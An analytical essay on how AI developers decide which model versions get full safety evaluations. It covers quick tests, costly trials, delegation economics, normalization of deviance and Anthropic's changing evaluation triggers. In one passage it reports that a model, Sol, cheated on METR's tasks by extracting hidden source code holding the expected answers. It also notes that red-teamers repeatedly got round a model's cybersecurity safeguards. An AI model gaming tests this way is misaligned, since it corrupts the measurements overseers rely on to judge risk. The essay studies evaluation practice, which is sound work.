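# Who decides when an AI model gets a full safety evaluation

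## Quick tests, full evaluations and the decision between them

A safety evaluation tests what harm an AI model could do or help a person do. For example, evaluators ask the model for help with a weapon, or put it in a mock computer network to see whether it can break into another machine. The companies that build the most capable models run tests like these before release, and sometimes before their own staff may use a model. The results influence whether the company releases the model on schedule, releases it with extra safeguards, or delays it.

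A quick test is an automated or otherwise cheap check that a company can run on every version of a model within hours or days. A full evaluation is slow and costly, and relies on expert attackers, studies with human subjects or outside evaluators. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls the two kinds "scalable evaluations" and "deep dives", and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) calls them "preliminary" and "comprehensive" assessments. No developer can give everything it trains a full evaluation, so somebody has to pick the versions that get one, and that person may also have a release date to meet.

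### What the two grades involve

A typical quick test is a fixed set of questions that is marked automatically. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), the safety report OpenAI published with a family of three models, describes one. OpenAI keeps a bank of conversations modelled on hard cases from real use, has each new model reply, and counts the share of replies that stay within its content rules. On gore, the flagship model, Sol, stayed within the rules 70.8% of the time, compared with 80% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5, and 58.5% for the cheapest model, Luna. OpenAI gives no running time, but no step has to wait for a person, so a company can start such a test in the evening and read the scores the next morning.

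Automated tests can still require a lot of compute. For the same release, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours, or about 80 years on a single chip, to run automated attacks against its own safeguards.

The best public figures on the work a full evaluation takes come from a biology laboratory study. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help beginners with the bench work involved in making a virus. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. In one group, 77 people could use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, with safety filters off; the other 76 people had only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work without instruction on tasks such as keeping human cells alive and assembling DNA. Assessors scored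 the samples without knowing which group they came from. Participants attended an average of 37 sessions, so the study took about 22,600 hours of their time.

Four people in the chatbot group (5.2%) finished the core sequence of tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. Results from question sets had suggested that chatbots would help. According to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and whose researcher helped run the study, OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Chatbots may still help beginners, because so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect, and the chatbot group did better at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Still, the trial measured whether people could do the work, whereas a question set measures only whether a model can describe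 it.

The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people's dedicated attention for more than a year. Its cost falls between METR's estimates for two well-known biology question sets, about $0.4 million and $2.9 million. But once a question set exists, a company can run it on the next model for very little money, at least until models become too capable for it to be useful, which tends to happen within months. A new trial needs new participants, another eight weeks, and staff who know how to run one. METR thinks those staff are scarcer than the funding.

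Expert red-teaming, in which specialists attack a model to find ways round its safeguards, is faster. Four private organisations tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month from 3 June 2026, with visibility into the safeguards that no real attacker would have. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran several rounds of its own and in every round found a general-purpose way round the cybersecurity safeguards, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block the attacks the institute reported, and the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

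An outside evaluator can also measure ability, but the result may need a lot of interpretation. In a separate report, METR (2026) tried to estimate Sol's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, at which a model succeeds in half of its attempts. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. On one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. METR endorsed neither number, and relied partly on other test scores from OpenAI to judge that Sol was not far ahead of existing models.

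Most of these tests check whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which the company must have stronger safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to give significant help to someone with a basic technical education who wants to make and use a biological or chemical weapon. The result depends on elicitation, which means using prompting, tools or further training to draw out the most a model can do. A model that refuses a question may well be able to answer it, so serious testers use a version that seldom refuses and give it the best tools available. Even then, OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what users will eventually get out of a model. Elicitation was also incomplete in the laboratory study, where 40% of the chatbot group never uploaded a photograph of their work for the model to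 look at.

### Why most versions get only the quick test

A developer always has more than one model to test. Training produces a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages. Engineers then fine-tune the model (train it further on narrower material), distil it (train a smaller model to imitate it) or quantize it (store its numbers less precisely so that it costs less to run). Giving a model a new tool can also change what it can do, without any further training.

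Releases also come quickly. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, came out on 11 December 2025. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) followed 12 weeks later, the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) seven weeks after that, the GPT-5.6 card after another 11 weeks and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) after another eight. The sessions of the biology trial alone took eight weeks. Within four weeks of Astra's launch, OpenAI had added two more models and a line of always-on agents called dots to Astra's card. Coverage can be uneven even within one release. OpenAI replayed past conversations to forecast how often GPT-5.6 would break its content rules, but only for Sol.

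According to METR, companies typically have a few days to a few weeks between the end of training and launch, and four new frontier models came out while the biology trial was running. METR accepts that a trial for every release is infeasible. It proposes perhaps two a year, to check how far the question sets can be trusted, with quick tests on each model in between. It limits the proposal to releases that a company can partly take back, for example by tightening the safeguards on a model it hosts itself. This seems about right for human studies, but someone still has to decide whether a particular model is too risky to wait for the next scheduled trial.

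### Four decisions, and who could make them

People tend to speak of "the decision to test" a model as though it were one choice. There are at least four:

1. Coverage: do the company's safety rules apply to this version at all?
2. Sufficiency: is the quick test enough, or does this version need a full evaluation? The rule or decision that causes a full evaluation to run is the trigger.
3. Duration: how long may the full evaluation take, and which checkpoint do the evaluators get?
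4. Release: given the results, does the version go out, to whom, and with which safeguards?

A short testing window can prevent a full evaluation even after someone has decided to run one. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists some publicly available testing times. The blogger compiled the list with an AI model and spot-checked it, so the details need some caution. According to the list, METR spent three weeks on GPT-5, while the UK AI Security Institute had three working days with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, also had access to Opus 4.6 but gave no formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long, and Anthropic launched the model without one.

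Release can mean release to the company's own staff. Before making Astra widely available internally as a coding agent, OpenAI required an alignment evaluation that could block internal use. Alignment here means roughly whether the model stays within the limits people set for it.

The product team, which builds the model or feature and is responsible for its release date, could make any of the four decisions. It knows the version best, but it also faces schedule pressure because it bears the consequences of missing the date. The decisions could instead go to the company's safety function, the staff, officer or committee who assess risk and are not responsible for the date, but they may depend on the product team to learn that a version exists. The chief executive is responsible for both safety and revenue. A board can overrule the chief executive, but it relies on the information management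 gives it.

An outside body could also decide, though outside evaluators now mostly supply measurements. METR examined GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but it warned readers not to treat the work as formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that rested on non-public information. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) sets out similar terms for outside testers in general. Their pay never depends on the results, and OpenAI approves what they publish.

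The remaining option is a fixed numerical rule, such as "run the full evaluation whenever effective compute has tripled since the last one". Effective compute measures progress by combining the computation used in training with improvements in algorithms. It has tripled when a new model performs as well as the old one would have with three times the training computation. A rule like this takes the decision away from people working under time pressure. But someone still has to choose the tasks used to compare the two models, and Anthropic called the method an open research question when it used the measure in its 2025 policy.

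### One update, from start to finish

Suppose a company released a model called M4 in March, after a full evaluation placed it below the biology threshold. In June, the product team fine-tunes M4 on laboratory manuals, connects it to a search tool, and promises customers the new version, M4.1, in three weeks.

The company's rules cover new models and any update that is "significantly more capable". A rule based on effective compute might exempt M4.1, since nobody has retrained the underlying model. The product lead thinks of M4.1 as a feature. Whether anyone has to test it depends on how much more capable it is, which nobody knows without testing it. If the product lead decides whether the rules cover M4.1, it could go untested. Here, a member of the safety staff sees M4.1 on the launch calendar and asks for the quick test.

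In an overnight quick test without its search tool, M4.1 scores 68% on the biology questions, up from 61% for M4. The company's alarm line is 70%, so by that result the quick test is enough. A researcher then turns the search tool on, repeats half the questions and gets 73%. The company set the 70% line long ago, but that doesn't settle which set-up to use, so somebody has to decide which one counts as the test.

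The head of safety decides that the higher score counts and orders a full evaluation. An outside evaluator asks for four weeks, but the launch is 16 days away. The company chooses to keep the launch date and gives the evaluator nine working days with the current checkpoint, while the product team continues training the model. The evaluator drops its planned study with novices and does only red-teaming.

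Two days before launch, the evaluator reports no sign that M4.1 has reached the threshold. Two of the longest tests are unfinished, and the tested checkpoint differs slightly from the model customers will get. The chief executive receives this as one line in a summary, without those caveats: no evidence that M4.1 crosses the threshold. The chief executive approves the release, which is reasonable given that line.

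Nobody in this case broke a rule. The chief executive had the formal authority, but a launch calendar, a software setting and a nine-day window had already determined most of what could be known. Coverage is probably the hardest of the four decisions for an outsider to check afterwards, because if the product lead's view had prevailed, a board or regulator would have had no test report to read.

Evidence about how companies handle these choices is patchy. Economic theory can predict what people who stand to lose from a delay will tend to choose, but its assumptions may not fit any actual firm. Written policies and laws show who has authority, but little about how they use it near a deadline. Companies' own accounts of their failures are more detailed, but the companies choose what to disclose, and press reports often depend on a few employees who saw part of what happened. Records of skipped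 tests in ordinary software projects and experiments on time pressure provide counts and comparisons, but mostly from settings where mistakes have far less serious consequences.

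## Theory: what happens when the people who bear the delay decide on the test

A full evaluation takes time whether or not it finds anything, so a sensible rule is to run one when the harm it would prevent, on average, is larger than the cost of waiting. Four quantities matter:

- *p*, the chance that a version still has a serious flaw after the quick test
- *d*, the chance that the full evaluation finds the flaw in time for the company to fix it
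- *H*, the harm the flaw would otherwise cause, expressed in money
- *C*, the cost of the delay

The full evaluation is worth running when p × d × H > C.

Now suppose the product team decides. It is responsible for the release date, so assume it bears all of C. If the flaw hurts people, most of the harm falls on users, bystanders and the rest of the company, and the team bears only a share, s. The team gains from the full evaluation only when s × p × d × H > C. If s is a tenth, the expected harm averted has to exceed ten times the cost of the delay before the team wants the test.

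### A worked example

In this example, which uses fictitious figures, 2% of versions have a serious flaw. The quick test catches 70% of the flawed versions and gives a false alarm on 10% of the sound ones. The full evaluation finds 90% of flaws, and the delay costs $20 million. A flaw does $5 billion of harm, and the team bears a tenth of it.

Out of 1,000 versions, 20 have the flaw. The quick test raises an alarm on 14 of them and passes 6. It also raises an alarm on 98 of the 980 sound versions and passes 882. So 888 versions pass and 6 of those are flawed, which makes p about 0.68% after a clean result. Of the 112 versions that set off an alarm, 14 are flawed, or 12.5%.

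| Quick test | Versions per 1,000 | Chance of a flaw (p) | Harm a full evaluation averts, per version | Team's share of that | Cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 888 | 0.68% | $30.4 million | $3.0 million | $20 million |
| Alarm | 112 | 12.5% | $562.5 million | $56.3 million | $20 million |

After an alarm, the team and the company both want the full evaluation. After a clean result, the team would skip it, while a company that counted all the harm would run it and come out about $10 million ahead on average. They therefore disagree only about versions that pass the quick test, which here are 89% of the total. The team would follow up every alarm, so a board that checked only those cases would find no problem.

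The disagreement ends once the team bears about 66% of the harm (20 divided by 30.4), so a bonus scheme that raised the team's share from 10% to 50% wouldn't change any decisions in this example.

The same threshold applies to the chief executive. If the company bears less than 66% of the harm and all of the delay, a chief executive who looks only at the company's own losses will skip the test too. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) describes this problem for open-weight models, which a developer publishes for anyone to run. Misuse harms third parties whom the developer does not insure, and weak liability law lets the developer ignore that harm. (The paper also describes the opposite case, in which a company restricts access more than the public would want because restriction protects its revenue.) Taking the decision away from the product team helps only if the person who decides instead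 bears, or cares about, a much larger share of the harm.

A clean result on a quick test is good evidence against common failures but poor evidence against rare ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) treats the strength of this evidence as a calculation from the harm rate and the number of prompts. A model that misbehaves on 1% of prompts has only about a 0.5% chance of getting through 520 independent prompts without a failure, while one that misbehaves on 0.1% has a 59% chance. A rare failure can still do $5 billion of harm if enough people use the model.

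One way out is to make it harder for a model to be cleared by the quick test. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, recommend starting with cheap tests on which failure is informative and moving to more expensive ones when the results are unclear or worrying. One example is HonestCyberEval, a hacking test that shows the model which lines of code contain the weakness. A model that fails with that much help is unlikely to manage a real attack, but one that succeeds may or may not be dangerous.

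In the worked example, suppose the company lowers its alarm line so that the quick test catches 95% of flaws but also raises false alarms on 30% of sound versions. After a clean result, p falls to about 0.15%, and a full evaluation would avert only $6.6 million of harm, so nobody should run one. After an alarm, p is about 6%, and even the team's tenth of the averted harm ($27 million) exceeds the cost of the delay. The team and the company now agree in every case about whether to run a full evaluation. But 31% of versions need one instead of 11%, and the team would have preferred the old line, so they now disagree about who should set the line.

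### Deadlines and hidden shortcuts

So far the team has declined the test openly, but a person under deadline can often take a shortcut without telling anyone. Robert Austin (2001) modelled software developers in this position in *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development*. INFORMS, the society that published the paper, gives an example from Austin in its press release *Turn Up the Schedule Pressure, Improve the Quality, Says O.R. Study* (2001). Developers who were late with the software for a new factory took a shortcut that they knew would eventually crash the system, but only after their part in it had become less obvious. They met the deadline, but the software failed a few months later, and the shutdown cost more than a late installation would have.

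The model has two developers who compete for the favour of one manager. Each gets a task with a deadline, and with probability q the deadline is too tight for good work. Each developer knows only their own deadline. A developer whose deadline is too tight can admit to being late or take a shortcut that the manager can't detect. Admitting it brings a career penalty, K, but only if the other developer appears to be on time. A shortcut damages the product and therefore the company's reputation, which hurts both developers. Each loses Q₁ if one of them takes a shortcut and Q₂ if both do. Austin assumes that Q₁ < Q₂ < K.

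When a developer has an impossible deadline and expects their colleague to be honest, admitting to being late will look bad only if the colleague's deadline was feasible. The expected penalty for honesty is therefore (1 − q) × K. The penalty for the shortcut is Q₁, so honesty is the better choice when q is above 1 − Q₁/K. *Impact of time pressure on software quality* (Basten, Müller and colleagues, 2021) uses penalties of K = 4, Q₁ = 2 and Q₂ = 3, which puts the threshold at one half. When 40% of deadlines are impossible (q = 0.4), the expected penalty is 2.4 for honesty and 2 for the shortcut. When 60% are impossible, the expected penalty for honesty falls to 1.6.

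Below the threshold, both developers take a shortcut every time they face an impossible deadline. Managers usually respond to shortcuts by adding slack to the schedule. With these numbers, slack that lowers q from 40% to 20% halves the shortcuts, but slack that lowers q from 60% to 40% raises them from none to 40% of all tasks. Austin shows that slack does not always protect quality, and that a manager can even eliminate shortcuts by setting aggressive deadlines, because being late carries little stigma when almost everyone is late. He advises managers to keep two sets of dates, with padded estimates for planning and tight targets for the developers.

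The result is fragile because developers can get stuck cutting corners even above the threshold. If your colleague always cuts corners, they always look punctual, so you incur the full K when you admit that you are late. Austin's prediction holds only if both developers settle on honesty when it is available, and when Basten and colleagues had students play the game, shortcuts did not vanish at the predicted threshold. Derek Jones, who writes the software blog *The Shape of Code*, thinks the analysis has no practical use because nobody has reasonable estimates of the penalties. Jones also points out that if managers make lateness painless, developers may always ask for more time.

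A product lead who needs four more weeks for a full evaluation is in much the same position as Austin's developer. The request stands out if every other team ships on time, but not if launches slip all the time. But a company can't treat a date it has promised to customers as a stretch goal, and it doesn't recover sales lost to a rival just because other teams are late too. Frequent lateness could shrink the career penalty without reducing C, so aggressive deadlines are probably a poor remedy for AI launches. Austin's separation of planning dates from targets looks more useful, because a launch plan could include the weeks for a full evaluation from the start.

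### The case for leaving the decision with the team

The people who built a version know what they trained it on, which tools they connected to it and which results looked odd. A safety officer who covers twenty versions may know little more than the quick-test score. Economists have studied this trade-off between knowledge and bias for decades, and not all their results favour giving the decision to the safety officer.

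Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a boss and a subordinate choose among projects whose payoffs neither knows at the start, and each decides how much effort to put into finding out. If the boss learns the payoffs, she picks the project she prefers. Otherwise, because a blind choice could be much worse, she does best to approve whatever the subordinate proposes, which gives the subordinate real authority without the formal right to decide.

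The right to decide therefore makes a difference only when the head of safety and the product team both know the facts about a version. If the head of safety learns them for one version in five and the product team for four in five, independently, both know in 16% of cases, and who has the right to decide makes no difference in the other 84%.

Subordinates gain real authority when their boss is overloaded or a decision is urgent. A boss with more subordinates learns less about each one's work. To model urgency, Aghion and Tirole let the boss investigate a proposal for as long as she likes while the product's selling life runs out. Each extra day loses a day of sales, and is worthwhile only if she finds a reason to overrule the proposal while there is still time to profit from the better choice. The shorter the product's life, the sooner she stops investigating and approves the proposal. AI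 developers now replace their leading models every two or three months. In this model, a faster release cycle shifts control to the product team even if the written policy stays the same.

There are good reasons to hand over formal authority as well. A subordinate whom nobody can overrule has more reason to investigate, because the work will not be wasted. Such a subordinate may also be more candid, because when the two want very different things, a subordinate who expects to be overruled does better to keep the boss ignorant. For example, a product team that fears a veto from the safety function might not mention that its new version has a search tool.

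Aghion and Tirole conclude that a boss should delegate a decision when it matters little to her and a lot to her subordinate, she can trust the subordinate, and she has little expertise in it. They note that firms usually keep central control of decisions that affect the rest of the business. A dangerous release affects the whole company and people outside it, so the choice to skip a full evaluation is poorly suited to delegation by most of these criteria.

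In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole discuss a case that fits AI releases better than their main model does, in which the subordinate already knows of one option that is good for him and bad for the boss. Delegation can then make him investigate less, because he can always fall back on that option. For a product team, such an option could be releasing a version because a quick test found no problems. Aghion and Tirole suggest that the boss rule the option out in advance, or keep a veto for the circumstances in which it turns out to be harmful. A trigger for the full evaluation, written before anyone has a launch date to defend, would rule it out in advance.

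Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, compares delegating to a better-informed but biased subordinate with asking for the subordinate's advice. If the team always wants less testing than the company does, the company discounts the team's advice, the team anticipates this, and only a rough message gets through. Delegation uses everything the team knows, but the decision leans the team's way. Dessein finds that delegation is better as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the boss's uncertainty, and that in some cases the boss does best to delegate to an intermediary. Arve and Honryo (2025), in *Delegation in Teams*, describe a similar trade-off when several people hold part of the information. Colleagues tell more to a decision-maker whose preferences are close to theirs, but that person's bias distorts the decision.

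Dessein's result depends on the kind of decision. It comes from a model in which the choice is a matter of degree, such as how many days to test, and an error of a given size is equally bad in either direction. *Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Norman Sørensen, 2014) studies decisions with only two options, such as whether to run the full evaluation or whether to release the model. Delegation loses its advantage in these decisions. If the boss knows nothing herself, advice and delegation lead to the same outcome when the bias is small, and advice is better when the bias is large. If she has some information, she does better to keep the decision and take advice.

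A small example in their framework shows why even a biased team is worth listening to. Half of all versions are safe. The company earns 1 from releasing a safe version and loses 1 from releasing a flawed one, and the team gets an extra 1 in credit whenever a safe version ships. The team privately sees a signal between 0 and 1 that tends to be higher for safe versions. The company would prefer to release when the signal is above 0.5, but the team recommends release when it is above 0.33. This raises the share of flawed versions released from 25% to 44% and lowers the share of safe versions held back from 25% to 11%. The company earns 0.22 per version by following the team, compared with 0.25 if it could see the signal itself and nothing if it ignored the team. The company loses little from the bias here because a flawed release does no more damage than a safe one earns. It would lose much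 more if a flawed release did $5 billion of harm and a delay cost $20 million.

Dessein finds that a boss who keeps a veto over a subordinate's decisions usually does worse than one who delegates fully, except when their conflict of interest is extreme. Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication*, replies that a veto beats delegation, whatever the size of the conflict, if it makes the subordinate drop bad projects he would otherwise have carried out and such projects are common enough. If Marino is right, a safety function that has never blocked a release may still be doing its job, since the worst versions never reach it, but its record would look the same if it approved everything.

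In *Research and the Approval Process*, whose main application is drug regulation, Henry and Ottaviani (2019) find that when evidence is expensive enough, giving authority to the party that gathers it is best for society. An eight-week human study is expensive, but their measure of what is best adds up the payoffs of the tester and the approver, so the result applies to AI only if one of the two represents the people a flawed model could hurt.

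These results favour giving the team a large say in how to test and for how long, because its knowledge matters most there and the choice is a matter of degree. They give much less support to letting the team decide alone whether a clean result on the quick test is enough. That is a yes-or-no decision, the company can use the test score to make it, and in the worked example the team's view of the stakes differs from the company's by a factor of ten.

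### When skipping the test seems to work

In all the models above, people calculate what to do. The sociologist Diane Vaughan's *System Effects* explains how an organisation can drift into danger without anyone deciding that the risk is worth taking. In what she calls the normalization of deviance, people depart from a safety standard, nothing visibly goes wrong, and the departure becomes the new standard.

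The original case is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986 after the rubber seals in a booster rocket failed in cold weather. Vaughan began with a theory much like the one in the formula. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan expected to find calculating managers who had broken the rules to keep to the schedule, but the archives showed that NASA had consistently followed a clear procedure. Engineers had seen hot gas eroding the seals on earlier flights. They made repairs, the shuttle kept returning safely, and they came to regard the erosion as an acceptable risk.

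NASA did stop flights for plainly dangerous problems, such as a cracked fuel duct. But Vaughan writes that its schedule and budget left no room for a thorough hazard analysis of ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to withstand. The worked example shows the same pattern, in which an organisation under schedule pressure responds to alarms but skips the slow investigation when there is no alarm.

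Normalization changes p, the estimated chance of a flaw, so it can happen even to a team that bears all the harm. In the worked example, if a team skips the full evaluation after ten clean quick tests, there is a 93% chance that none of the ten versions was flawed. If flaws were five times as common, the chance would still be 71%. Ten releases without visible harm are therefore very weak evidence about which rate is the true one, even though at the higher rate each full evaluation would avert about $150 million of harm. The team will probably feel that it has learned much more. A flawed version may also do no visible harm for months, which makes the evidence even weaker.

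Vaughan also explains why NASA's safety staff did not step in. They got their money and authority from the organisation they were checking, and they could not run their own tests to challenge the engineers' conclusions. An outside safety panel was independent but visited infrequently. Senior managers reviewed each launch, but they relied on the project groups' analysis, so the reviews confirmed what the groups already believed. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, and it is close to Aghion and Tirole's uninformed boss, except that nobody was hiding anything.

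After the Challenger accident in 1986, a presidential commission told NASA to set up a safety office with direct authority over all safety work. NASA created the office, but each space centre's safety staff still reported to the centre's director and were funded by the activities they were supposed to oversee. NASA hired more safety staff and later cut them. In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up after insulating foam hit its wing. Foam strikes had become routine by then. A safety function can evidently be called independent for 17 years without having the money or the tests it needs to act independently.

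Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that the same conditions exist at AI developers: pressure to release, reassurance from past releases, safety findings that don't reach the people who decide, and companies that write and enforce their own rules. They recommend that a company require positive evidence of safety before each stage of a release, and that the people who can stop a release be different from those who can approve it.

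Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that this proves little. They chose their cases, which also include the Three Mile Island reactor accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and such investigations follow disasters. The cases leave out organisations that skipped checks for years without a disaster, so they can't show how often skipping checks leads to one. A company may also relax a test because it has learned that the test was useless. Barkett and colleagues suggest checking whether a company changes its safety policy after new safety findings, in which case it is probably learning, or after rivals' releases, in which case normalization is more likely. The problem could be worse in AI than it was with the shuttle, because NASA's engineers could inspect a damaged seal after each flight, while a company that skips an evaluation may have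 nothing to inspect.

### What the models assume

In the formula, the team bears all of the cost of delay and a tenth of the harm, but neither share has to be that size. The team's decisions depend on the ratio of the two, so a team that bears a tenth of each would make exactly the decisions the company would want. Staff who own company stock are a little closer to that position, because a scandal or a late launch would cost them money.

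Reputation could raise s a lot. A company that became known for a disaster might lose more than the damages it had to pay, and the risk of that loss could justify a full evaluation on commercial grounds alone. But reputation's effect on the product team depends on whether anyone can trace the harm back to the decision to skip the test. Austin assumed that managers usually can't do this with software. Tracing the harm may be even harder with an AI model, because it might come from a stranger's misuse a year later, after the team has moved on to another project.

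Many people who work on AI also care about the harm for its own sake. Barkett and colleagues grant that AI developers are far more aware of their risks than NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage, and that the large ones employ substantial safety teams. A product lead who cared as much about harm to strangers as about a missed launch date would have an s close to 1 under any bonus scheme, and the conflict in the formula would disappear. No economic model can establish how common such people are, or whether they feel a 0.68% chance of disaster as strongly in the week of a launch as at other times. They could also still misjudge p because of normalization.

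The theory also assumes the numbers are known. Mougan and colleagues say that how to weigh what an evaluation reveals against its burden is an open research problem, and small disagreements can reverse the decision. In the worked example, the full evaluation after a clean quick test is worth its cost only if the harm exceeds about $3.3 billion. A safety officer who estimates the harm at $5 billion will want the full evaluation, and a product lead who estimates it at $3 billion will not, even if both care equally about everyone affected. Someone who sees only that the product lead skipped the evaluation can't tell whether the reason was the release date or an honest estimate of H.

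## Anthropic's written rules: from a numerical trigger to the company's judgement

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has included a preset trigger of this kind since September 2023. The policy is voluntary, and Anthropic deals with its legal duties in separate documents. The trigger was originally two fixed intervals, but since February 2026 it has depended mostly on the company's own view of how much more capable a new model is.

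### Fixed intervals, 2023

In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to test its models for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training. It also promised to test them every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools. These triggers were fixed in advance, so nobody had to decide whether a particular model looked worrying enough to evaluate.

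Anthropic paired the fourfold interval with a safety margin. It aimed to set its alarm lines low enough that a model just reaching one would need about six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. If a model scored just below the line, its effective compute could grow fourfold before the next evaluation was due, and it would still need a further increase of about 1.5-fold to reach the danger point. This gave evaluators some time to work while training continued. If a model crossed the line before the matching safeguards were ready, Anthropic was to pause training.

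The testing dates were fixed, but the depth of the testing could vary. Evaluators could begin with a simple multiple-choice test and go on to more thorough testing only if the model did well.

Anthropic also promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could support a pause in training, or a long gap between training and release. A company that has budgeted for a delay loses less when one comes, which makes C in the formula smaller. Version 2.2 has no such financial promise, only procedures for a pause and a promise to prepare staff for a possible pause. Version 3.4 has none of these.

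### The lapses of 2024

In October 2024 Anthropic published version 2.0 together with a review of how well it had kept to version 1.0. It listed four lapses:

- Staff had finished the latest round of evaluations three days after the three-month limit.
- Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
- In one area, staff had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold margin, and had relied on observation and rough predictions.
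- Staff had replaced the sample tasks for testing autonomy without amending the policy, which one reading of an ambiguous passage would have required.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. It then lengthened the interval from three months to six. It explained that the extra three days had given staff time to improve their elicitation, and that a longer interval would avoid rushed, lower-quality work. In the policy's change log, it added that the three-month cycle had led teams to prioritise frequent evaluations over thorough ones and better methods.

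This is a believable account of what a tight deadline does. Everyone could see the date, but only a specialist would notice that a test had left out step-by-step reasoning, so Austin's model would predict the shortcut there. But the deadline came from the safety rule itself, so the evaluators were under schedule pressure even though none of the four lapses, as Anthropic described them, had to do with a launch.

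The change also resembles the drift that Vaughan described at NASA, since Anthropic missed a limit and responded by doubling it. It could have kept the three-month limit and hired more evaluators, if it could find them. The facts Anthropic disclosed fit both this less charitable interpretation and its own explanation. Better elicitation in later rounds would be the best evidence for its explanation.

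Anthropic's official view was that the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. A member of its Alignment Stress-Testing team, who had worked on the policy, wrote on the discussion forum LessWrong that the under-elicitation had been significant, but that the models were so far below the thresholds that better elicitation would not have taken them across. If so, the weak elicitation did no harm. But under-elicitation makes a model more likely to test below a threshold, and that error would matter a lot for a model close to one.

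The old rule on autonomy was less firm than it looked. Version 1.0 set the threshold at 50% success on a set of tasks in its appendix, but described those tasks as placeholders that would almost certainly change. A critic on LessWrong accused Anthropic of misdescribing its own threshold, then withdrew the accusation after other readers compared the passages. The same discussion covered a complaint from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management, that version 2.0 replaced precise numbers with a request for trust. SaferAI seems right about the direction of the change, but its complaint overstates how precise version 1.0 was.

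### "Notably more capable"

Anthropic replaced the fixed intervals in version 2.0 with a procedure in two stages, and the wording of the trigger was still the same in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). Staff first ran a preliminary assessment, which was a quick test, and compared the model with the last one that had been through a comprehensive assessment. A new comprehensive assessment was due if the model was "notably more capable", which meant at least one of two things:

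1. On automated tests in risk-relevant areas, the model had gained the equivalent of a fourfold increase in effective compute.
2. Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. Anthropic counted this in calendar time because it had no way to measure how much such improvements added.

For a model that met neither condition, "no further testing is necessary".

Because each model is compared with the last fully tested one, a company can't avoid the comprehensive assessment by making a series of small improvements. Suppose three successive versions each gain a factor of 1.6 over the one before. The third has then gained a factor of 4.1 over the last fully tested model and needs the comprehensive assessment, even though no single step came near fourfold.

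At the rate of progress Anthropic assumed, the two conditions would have been met at about the same time. It estimated that the effective compute of leading models grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, a fourfold gain takes a little under five months.

The rule is less likely to catch an update like M4.1, the invented biology update. M4.1 comes three months after M4's full evaluation, so the six months have not passed. Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining, before any fine-tuning, and on a weighted mix of datasets in subjects such as coding and science. A jump in biology alone might barely change the average. M4.1 would then get a full evaluation only if someone chose to order one.

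Once a comprehensive assessment was under way, the rule was more demanding, and Anthropic had to make a positive case that the model was well below each threshold, using a version of the model without the safety training that makes it refuse. If it couldn't, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold. An evaluator who found no sign of danger but left two of the longest tests unfinished, as happened with M4.1, might not have met this requirement. The time limit was less strict, as staff were "ideally" to finish the testing and the decision within about a month.

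### The argument over "routinely"

In the new text, Anthropic wrote that it would "routinely" test its models, without saying how often. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical post on LessWrong, objects to the word and argues that the company could simply have promised a comprehensive assessment at least every six months, instead of routinely checking whether six months have passed.

The staff member from the Stress-Testing team replied that the policy already said this and that the complaint contradicted itself. Another reader saw no contradiction. The old deadline was for finishing an evaluation, which is awkward when nobody knows how long one will take, and the new deadline was for starting it. This reader thought the change was reasonable, but it meant that nobody could quite say Anthropic would complete an assessment every six months. The critic agreed that the company surely intended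 no more than six months, and objected mainly that loose wording makes it hard to state what a company has promised.

Taken literally, the text allows a longer gap than anyone in the discussion seemed to want. If staff ran preliminary assessments every three months, one could fall just short of the six-month mark and the next just short of nine months. The comprehensive assessment could then take another month, making the gap about ten months. This probably wouldn't happen by accident, because staff can tell from a calendar when six months have passed. The vague word matters more for the compute condition, because nobody can know that a model has gained fourfold until somebody runs the tests.

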